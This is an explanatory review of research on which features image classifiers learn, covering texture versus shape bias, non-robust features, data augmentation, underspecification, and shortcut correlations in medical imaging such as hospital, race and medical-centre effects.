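Both texture and shape predict what an object is, and researchers have argued since 2018 about which one image networks use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on pictures whose shape and texture came from different objects. A program repainted one photograph with the surface of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted 1,280 such pictures into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network.

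A network can do well on ImageNet without learning an object's whole shape. One restricted to patches of 9×9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which makes texture useless as a cue, and a network of the same design reached only 10.0%. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

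Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the preference for texture to the usual practice of training on random crops of each photograph, which often cut off the object's outline. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its share of shape answers from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 71.1%. The researchers could also decode more shape information from the later layers than the networks used in their answers.

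Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conflict test itself. The repainted surface covered the background as well as the object, which increased its area, and it carried colours and bits of outline as well as texture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a 6×6 grid disrupts local shape too. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original pictures.

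| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the standard network's accuracy far more than removing texture did. Newer training methods closed much of the gap with people without changing the architecture, and CLIP nearly matched people. But not all newer designs improved. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24.0% of its accuracy without local shape.

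The two tests can disagree about the same network because the conflict test measures which cue has more weight, while the suppression test measures whether the network stays accurate without one of them. For example, a network might compute 3t + 2s, where t is the category suggested by texture and s the one suggested by shape, each +1 or −1. When the cues conflict, the output always follows texture, so the conflict test finds a total texture bias. But if the experimenter removes texture (t = 0), shape alone still gives the right answer, and the network loses no accuracy.

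The tests also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a surface covered with many small bottles as texture, although each bottle has an outline. A 6×6 grid divides a 224-pixel picture into pieces about 37 pixels wide, and shuffling those pieces breaks up outlines of roughly that size. The second group would therefore classify some of what Geirhos and colleagues called texture as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends on small parts of a picture and uses their arrangement less than people do.

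Burgert and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness, because the treatments differed in strength. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The greater loss of accuracy from shuffling is therefore partly to be expected. They acknowledge that their methods reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

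Neither side's evidence supports a fixed preference built into convolutional networks. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of image, the models trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied most on texture, and many of those trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A network can also use patterns that people don't perceive. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness is random noise with standard deviation 1 plus a shift of 0.02, upward for one label and downward for the other. The sign of one pixel predicts the label 50.8% of the time. Over the whole image, the shifts add up to 200 and the noise adds up to a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum predicts the label 97.7% of the time. Moving every pixel by 0.04 in the opposite direction lowers the accuracy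 to 2.3%, although each change is tiny compared with the noise.

Small changes of this kind, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer, are called adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these perturbations change real features of the data that are highly predictive but easy to disturb and meaningless to people. They call these features non-robust. Many researchers had previously thought the perturbations exploited flaws in the network.

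Their main experiment trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They altered each photograph slightly until that network gave it a different label. A picture of a dog, for example, might now count as "cat", though a person would still see a dog.
3. They gave the altered pictures the new labels and trained a second network on them from scratch.
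4. They tested the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The second network classified many of the ordinary photographs correctly. It had never seen a picture labelled "cat" that looked like a cat to a person, so it must have learned to recognise cats from the imperceptible changes, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. In one version of the experiment, the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog was labelled "cat". The visible content then predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would have classified ordinary dogs as cats.

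The argument drew several published replies. In one, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran argued that some adversarial perturbations reflect quirks of a particular network and carry no useful feature of the data. This doesn't contradict the experiment, which showed only that some perturbations contain predictive patterns.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the training on apparently mislabelled pictures and again found good accuracy on normal ones. It also distinguished perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without adding or removing any features of the data. It noted that the 2019 theory does not address these bugs.

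Simplicity bias may explain part of this fragility. Using the pictures that paired a digit with a vehicle, Shah and colleagues searched for a single small perturbation that would make the network misclassify any image. In the one they found, 99.3% of the change was to the digit. Altering a few pixels there was enough to change the answer, because the network had learned nothing from the car or truck that could offset them.

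## Where do the developer's assumptions go?

Simplicity, availability and other properties of a feature make a model more likely to learn it during training, whatever the developer wanted. But people still collect the photographs, define the labels, design the network and choose the test. These choices favour some features over others, although few developers would describe them as claims about which features are relevant.

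### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose that photographs differ in only two ways: they show a cow or a camel, on grass or on sand. That gives four kinds of photograph. A yes-or-no property is any way of answering yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. Three of them split the four kinds evenly (six, counting their opposites):

| Photograph | Is it a cow? | Is there grass? | Is the animal on its usual background? |
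|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | yes | yes |
| Cow on sand | yes | no | no |
| Camel on grass | no | yes | no |
| Camel on sand | no | no | yes |

Every pair of rows agrees in exactly one column, so a cow on grass has as much in common with a camel on sand as with a cow on sand. Adding the remaining properties doesn't change this, because any two kinds then agree on exactly 8 of the 16. Satosi Watanabe derived the general result, known as the ugly duckling theorem, in 1969. The name comes from the fact that, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Anyone who ignores the third column because it seems contrived is already giving some properties more weight than others.

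The problem remains when the examples are labelled. If the training photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, four of the 16 properties label all of them correctly: "is a cow", "has grass", "is a cow on grass" and "is anything but a camel on sand". For a cow on sand, two of these properties give "cow" and two give "camel", so something other than the training examples has to decide between them. An engineer can do this by leaving the background off the feature list. In a network, a bias toward simple or large features may do it.

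Something has to determine how properties are weighted, and some weightings can be better than others. Someone who meets a tiger in the jungle, for example, does well to treat it like other tigers.

### Data, labels and architecture

The choice of training data can introduce an assumption that nobody would defend if it were written down. Bell and Wang cite Amazon's automated tool for screening job candidates, which ranked women's résumés lower, and attribute this to training résumés that came mostly from men. If a tool rewards resemblance to those résumés, anything more common on women's résumés counts against the applicant. Whoever assembles such a collection in effect assumes that good candidates will resemble past ones in every respect, including gender.

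Labels determine which part of a picture counts as the object and which as the background. Bell and Wang reproduce an ImageNet picture of an angler posing with a catch, labelled "tench", a freshwater fish. Each picture gets only one label, and the list includes "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person". Only the fish is therefore relevant, and a network that recognised the picture by the person would be using a spurious feature. If the same picture were labelled "angler", the person would be the object and the fish would be a background clue.

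An architecture can affect which features a model uses in ways that its description doesn't suggest. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The network reads a patient's records in time order and carries information forward through a component called a recurrent unit. The researchers tried three types of unit, with five random starts each. On the ordinary test, all 15 networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale that combines how many injuries a network catches with how many of its alarms are correct.

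The records also show when each blood test was done and which other tests were done with it. Staff usually do routine tests in the morning and run extra tests at other times on patients who need closer monitoring. A network can therefore predict kidney injury partly from staff habits, which may differ in another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the test times in the records and removed blood tests not directly related to kidney injury. The networks' scores fell and varied more from one network to another, and the size of the fall depended on both the type of recurrent unit and the random initialization.

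Timing partly reflects staff habits, but it also matters medically because kidney function varies over the day. Still, a developer who picks a recurrent unit because it trains easily also influences how much the model relies on the ward's timetable.

### Augmentation

Developers often add altered copies of their training pictures, a technique called data augmentation. They may mirror, crop or recolour a photograph while keeping its label. *Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification* (2026) notes that these methods share an implicit assumption that the alteration doesn't change what the picture shows. A developer who changes colours at random is therefore assuming that colour is irrelevant to the label.

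*Planckian Jitter* (2022) points out that this is reasonable for cars and chairs, which come in many colours. The paper proposes using only the colour changes that different light sources would produce, and reports that this can work better when colour matters to the task.

Colour often matters in medical images. *Efficient Self-Supervised Barlow Twins from Limited Tissue Slide Cohorts for Colonic Pathology* (2024) found that randomly turning pictures of bowel tissue grey destroyed valuable information, while weak colour changes helped. The evidence on skin is less clear. In *Colour augmentation for improved semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021), colour changes helped some methods for outlining skin lesions and harmed two others. The researchers suspected that the changes in hue caused the harm, but switching them off did not improve those two methods' results.

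A test on robots gives a much clearer result. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera pictures and written instructions. For one version, they randomly varied the brightness, contrast and other properties of the training pictures, and shifted their hue by up to 180 degrees, enough to turn any colour into any other. On a standard set of simulated tasks, this version succeeded 89.8% of the time with colour pictures and 90.5% with grey ones. A version trained on unaltered pictures fell from 89.4% with colour to 10.0% with grey. The model trained on altered pictures had stopped using colour, but its ordinary score didn't show this because the tasks rarely required telling apart objects that differed only in colour.

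The researchers then trained models for a real arm, which had to pick up either a red ball or a blue one of the same shape. The arm succeeded 78.8% of the time without augmentation and 48.8% with it, about what it could achieve by choosing at random. In 90.2% of the augmented model's failures, the arm grasped the wrong ball. Keeping hue fixed and varying the other properties raised success to 95.0%. The effect may not be general, though. A second model, π0.5, succeeded 47.5% of the time without augmentation, 40.0% with it and 51.3% with hue fixed, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. That model often confused the colours even without augmentation.

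### The test set

Developers usually keep whichever model scores best, so the choice of test set also affects which features the final model uses. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined language models trained on SQuAD, a popular collection of questions that the models answer by picking out words from a passage. Researchers often test such models on collections from other sources, and take a high score as a sign that the model doesn't depend on quirks of SQuAD.

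Štefánik and colleagues measured that dependence directly for five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that appears near words from the question in the passage. For each shortcut, they compared a model's accuracy on questions the shortcut can solve with its accuracy on questions it can't. On three of the five outside collections, the model that appeared most robust was different from the one this measure identified. A developer who used either of two of these collections to choose a model could end up with one that depended on shortcuts 23% more. One likely reason is that the outside collections contain the same kinds of shortcut as SQuAD, so a model can do well on them without learning the intended task. The measure covers only shortcuts that researchers had already documented, so a model that does well on it may still rely on others.

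Even tests designed to expose unintended correlations can rank the same methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for methods meant to reduce reliance on such correlations. The best method on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image collection.

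To find out what each test measures, they trained one model normally and another with extra weight on examples from rare groups. They then compared how well the two models predicted the labels of the worst group:

K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)]

If the correlation makes a test hard, giving more weight to the exceptions should help, and K should be positive. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, so something else probably makes NICO++ hard. A developer who uses NICO++ to choose a method for countering background shortcuts is assuming that the correlation makes it hard.

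### Underspecification

Even when the data, labels, architecture and test are all fixed, chance can affect which features a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. In the cow and camel collection, the background helps a model classify the images, so repeated runs should all make the same kind of mistake. In an underspecified problem, the data don't determine which rule a model learns, so two runs of the same code can fail in different ways.

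An epidemic model with two parameters shows how this happens. The parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20, so the two pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at any one time peaks at about 1.5% with the first pair and about 48% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this kind of model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

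In their main experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They did something similar with 30 copies of a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures, varying only the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on damaged pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

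| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated pictures, the copies of ResNet-50 differed from one another about 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures had little or no correlation with how well it handled damaged ones. The larger network was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied, especially when the contrast changed. The variation on ObjectNet was much smaller, so underspecification doesn't affect every kind of shift equally.

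The seed can also change how much a model uses a particular unintended correlation. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. For each of many professions, they then compared how similar each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the actual share of women in the profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so a model could score well without a strong gender association.

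In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) examined what this means for comparing medical imaging methods. They considered methods whose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If a researcher trains each of two methods once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points. Even with an unlimited test set, if the two methods were equally good, a particular one of them would lead by 2.3 points or more about one time in 20. After adding the error from finite test sets, Sanchez and colleagues concluded that a lead must exceed about 3 points to be convincing. They took the 1-point figure from studies with small datasets, so it may be too high for larger ones.

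Some properties vary far more across seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness, the number of inputs for which a proof shows that no small perturbation can change the model's answer. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between the best and worst was 83%. An earlier study of ImageNet accuracy over 50 seeds found a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%.

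Models that give identical answers can still differ inside. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such models may assign conflicting importance to the same input features. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) added numbers to a network's embedding that the last layer ignored. No prediction changed, but the embedding became much more sensitive to colour changes and cropping. This would matter to anyone reusing the embedding for another task, since a new classifier might use the added numbers.

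### Four grounds for rejecting a correlation

When a model has learned something unwanted, researchers have to explain what is wrong with it. Bell and Wang studied how 287 machine learning papers do this. Only 12 used a causal definition of a spurious correlation. Most of the others relied on one or more of four other grounds, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

Bell and Wang illustrate the choice with a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on a metal token, which technicians place on the patient and which appears in the corner of the image. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia varied between hospitals. The table shows how each ground applies to that network.

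| Ground | Papers | Objection to using the token | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | It is not part of the lungs | What exactly the task is |
| Generalisability | 126 (44%) | Another hospital may place it differently | Which new data the correlation must hold in |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | A doctor would not use it | Which people to imitate, and how closely |
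| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | Patients may get the wrong diagnosis | Which harms count |
| Causal definition | 12 (4%) | It does not cause pneumonia | How to establish causes without intervening |

The objections lead to the same conclusion about the token, but they can lead to different conclusions in other cases. One paper in the survey treated flowers as spurious in ImageNet's pictures of insects because a flower is not part of an insect. That judgment of relevance assumes the task is to name an isolated object. A naturalist might well use the plant to help identify the insect.

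Judging a correlation by whether it generalises still requires a developer to make choices, although this test seems more objective because its results can be measured. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so taken literally the test would make all correlations spurious. Researchers often ask instead that a correlation survive "natural" or "real-world" changes. Someone has to decide whether such changes mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation may survive one change but not the other.

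Deciding what counts as human-like requires an account of how people do the task. Most psychological research has used participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially in other societies. Developers also often want a system to outperform people, for instance at medical diagnosis, and it might do so by using patterns that people miss.

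Judging a correlation by its harm can mean rejecting one that is accurate. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that mostly draws female nurses reflects the present world, but it also reinforces a stereotype. Comments that mention minority groups are more likely to be abusive, but a filter that uses this correlation will also remove harmless comments by or about members of those groups.

The percentages depend on how Bell and Wang found the papers. They searched for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and included only papers with at least one citation and a freely available copy. This search could easily have missed research on causality that uses other terms, such as "confounding". The 4% therefore describes how researchers justify the word "spurious", and probably understates how much the field uses causal ideas. Bell and Wang developed the four grounds from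 the first 65 papers and then applied them to the other 222, although they looked for papers that didn't fit.

### Are the assumptions lost?

Engineers who used HOG made some of these assumptions outside the feature code, when they collected photographs, labelled them and chose a test set. Those choices matter more when features are learned, because the model can use anything in the input that helps predict the label.

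A reviewer can reconstruct some of the developers' assumptions. The list of ImageNet labels shows that "angler" is missing. A hue range of ±180 degrees in the robot's training settings shows almost as clearly as the corresponding step in HOG that the developers assumed colour was irrelevant. However, HOG's code guarantees that swapping the red and blue channels has no effect, whereas random hue changes only discourage the model from using colour. Somebody had to test the model on grey pictures to find out how well that had worked.

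An augmentation setting can take effect without the developer thinking about it. The robot software that Watanabe and colleagues used has default augmentation settings that include hue changes of up to 18 degrees. A developer who accepts these defaults adopts someone else's judgment about how much colour matters.

Other choices can't be interpreted by reading the files. The name of a recurrent unit doesn't show how strongly a kidney model will rely on the time of day. To find out, developers have to train several models and change the times in their test records. D'Amour and colleagues also trained a version without the timestamp, and in this preliminary test it was just as accurate on ordinary data. However, the usual process of training and testing gave nobody a reason to consider leaving out the time of day.

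An explicit feature list doesn't guarantee that anyone thought about the assumptions behind it either. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Geneticists commonly group variants that almost always occur together and keep one from each group, and the 1,000 models kept different ones. The models were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy in the first group hardly predicted its accuracy in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135). Anyone could read which variants a model used, but they couldn't tell from the list whether it would work for the second group.

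## Do trained models use the correlations their designers intended?

Much of the best evidence on this question comes from hospitals. Two hospitals that treat the same disease have different scanners, patients and practices, so a network can learn correlations at one that don't hold at the other. Testing the network at a new hospital often reveals a problem. Showing which correlation caused it is harder, and published studies vary widely in how well they do that.

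### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to move. Mount Sinai's labels also counted an X-ray as pneumonia when its report mentioned the disease only as a possibility.

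The researchers measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC is higher than either because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals, and knowing where an image was taken helps with those comparisons.

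In this dataset, a model can predict pneumonia well from the hospital alone. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. If we randomly pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, the model ranks 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the ranking is random and half are correct. The AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a model that did not use the images.

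To test whether the networks used this correlation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
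| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better at the hospitals they were trained on and tended to do worse elsewhere. This is good evidence that they used the hospital to predict the diagnosis, because the researchers changed only that correlation. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

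A separate network also identified the source hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH pictures and 99.98% of Mount Sinai pictures. The metal token in Bell and Wang's example was a strong clue, but cropping it out would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

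A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, with air appearing white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used the differences between the images to help predict it.

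A model can also do well at other hospitals without using the intended correlation. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and do well at any hospital that uses chest tubes. But it might miss patients who have not had a tube inserted yet, who are the ones an emergency department needs it to find.

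### Beans and beer in knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18, a small image network, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer, a task that should have been impossible. The network ranked an avoider above a non-avoider in 63% of pairs for beans and 73% for beer (AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73). Some news reports mistakenly called these figures accuracies.

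The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study whose participants also answered questions about their diet. The researchers, quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, did not believe they had found "a hidden truth about beans or beer". They linked the predictions to other information in the images. Networks could identify a patient's sex from the same X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%, according to ZME Science. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found that patients differed considerably between clinics.

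Small differences between clinics are enough to produce scores like these. In an invented example, two clinics have the same number of patients, and 60% avoid beer at one and 40% at the other. Ranking patients by clinic alone then gives an AUC of 0.60.

The researchers tried to remove the clues by processing the images before training. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the networks would find other patterns instead. Hill mentions that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Gradient starvation would explain this, since removing the strongest cue lets the network learn the next strongest.

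A model can infer clinic, sex and race from these pictures, and the diet predictions must come from something other than diet. It is harder to tell how much the network used each cue because, as with texture and shape, removing one may hardly change the score if another can replace it.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

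The researchers looked for an explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. Networks trained on pictures from a single hospital and a single type of machine still worked, so differences in equipment are unlikely to be the main cause. One ninth of the picture was usually almost as good as the whole, and some information about race remained even when the researchers shrank the picture to 4×4 pixels.

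Because race was the training label in these experiments, they show that a network can learn to predict it, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease uses it. Gichoya and colleagues cite work by Seyyed-Kalantari and others in which diagnostic models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. A model that used race could produce this pattern, but so could one that ignored race, if the training labels were less reliable for some groups. A better test would adapt the pneumonia experiment by training several diagnostic models on data in which race and disease are correlated to different degrees, then checking whether their predictions differ.

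Race may also be harder to predict from other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that these predictions carried over to data from another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the training data.

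### Which medical centre a tissue sample came from

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. A pathology foundation model is a network trained on a very large collection of these scans, usually without labels, to turn each small patch into an embedding. Other developers then train classifiers on the embeddings, which takes far fewer labelled examples than training from scratch. If the embedding contains an unwanted feature, every classifier built on it can use that feature.

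Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so each medical centre leaves recognisable traces in its images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public models on 2,000 image patches from five centres, covering five types of cancer (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach). At least three centres supplied patches of each type, so cancer type alone did not determine the centre.

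For each patch, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. They then calculated a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all patches. A value above 1 means that similar embeddings share a cancer type more often than a centre. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark.

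| Model | Robustness index | Cancer type predicted correctly | Centre predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 72.7% | 93.2% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

The last two columns give the accuracy of simple linear classifiers trained on the embeddings (shortened embeddings for the two Virchow models). Across all ten models, the classifiers identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, always more accurately than the cancer type. A linear classifier can identify the centre equally well from UNI and Virchow2 embeddings, but the two models' indices are far apart. The centre has much more influence in UNI on which patches count as similar.

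That influence affects a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. Suppose it labels a breast cancer patch "colon" because colon patches outnumber breast patches among its neighbours. All five centres supplied both types of cancer, so if the centre had no effect on the embedding, about one in five of those colon patches would come from the same centre as the breast patch. De Jong and colleagues found a larger share for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours with the wrong label came from the same centre as the misclassified patch in more than 95% of cases.

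These errors show that the nearest-neighbour classifier used the centre, because it decides only by the neighbours' votes. The evidence is weaker for linear classifiers, which could give the centre no weight. They made more mistakes on the patches that the nearest-neighbour method had misclassified because of the centre, but some patches may be difficult for any classifier.

Centres treat different kinds of patient, so information about the centre overlaps with medically relevant information. de Jong and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone could cleanly separate the two once a foundation model has recorded both. Their doubt counts against the view that a foundation model ought to record every visible difference, and that whoever trains the final classifier can make it ignore the centre.

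#### A benchmark of 20 models

Several of the same researchers joined a larger project, led by Jonah Kömen, which published its results in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the project's benchmark, PathoROB, covers about 100,000 patches, 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 centres. The researchers tested 20 foundation models and could identify the centre a patch came from using each model's features, with accuracies between 88% and 98%.

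In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the medical centre that supplied the patch with healthy tissue. Processing the images or embeddings afterwards substantially reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

PathoROB uses a revised robustness index that ignores neighbours matching a patch in both respects, or in neither. Suppose the 50 neighbours of a patch are distributed like this:

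| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 25 | 5 |
| Other cancer type | 15 | 5 |

The original index is (25 + 5) / (25 + 15) = 0.75. The 25 neighbours that match in both respects are in both the numerator and the denominator, so they pull the result towards 1, even though we cannot tell from them whether the cancer or the centre made them similar. The revised index leaves them out and compares the 5 neighbours that share only the cancer type with the 15 that share only the centre, which gives 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two influences are equal. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

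#### A margin for every image

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) pointed out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that the revised index can leave out most of the data. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node scans with and without tumours, many patches had no informative neighbours within the chosen distance, so only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model.

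Their alternative keeps searching until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind:

margin = (d_c − d_t) / (d_c + d_t)

Here d_t is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue type from another centre, and d_c is the average distance to the five nearest patches with a different tissue type from the same centre. If d_t is 0.2 and d_c is 0.3, the margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means the centre matters more than the tissue for that patch.

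Grisi and colleagues also tested 20 pathology models. The table shows six of them, along with DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs. The accuracies are for a nearest-neighbour classifier, with each category weighted equally.

| Model | Tumour or normal | Centre | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
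| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
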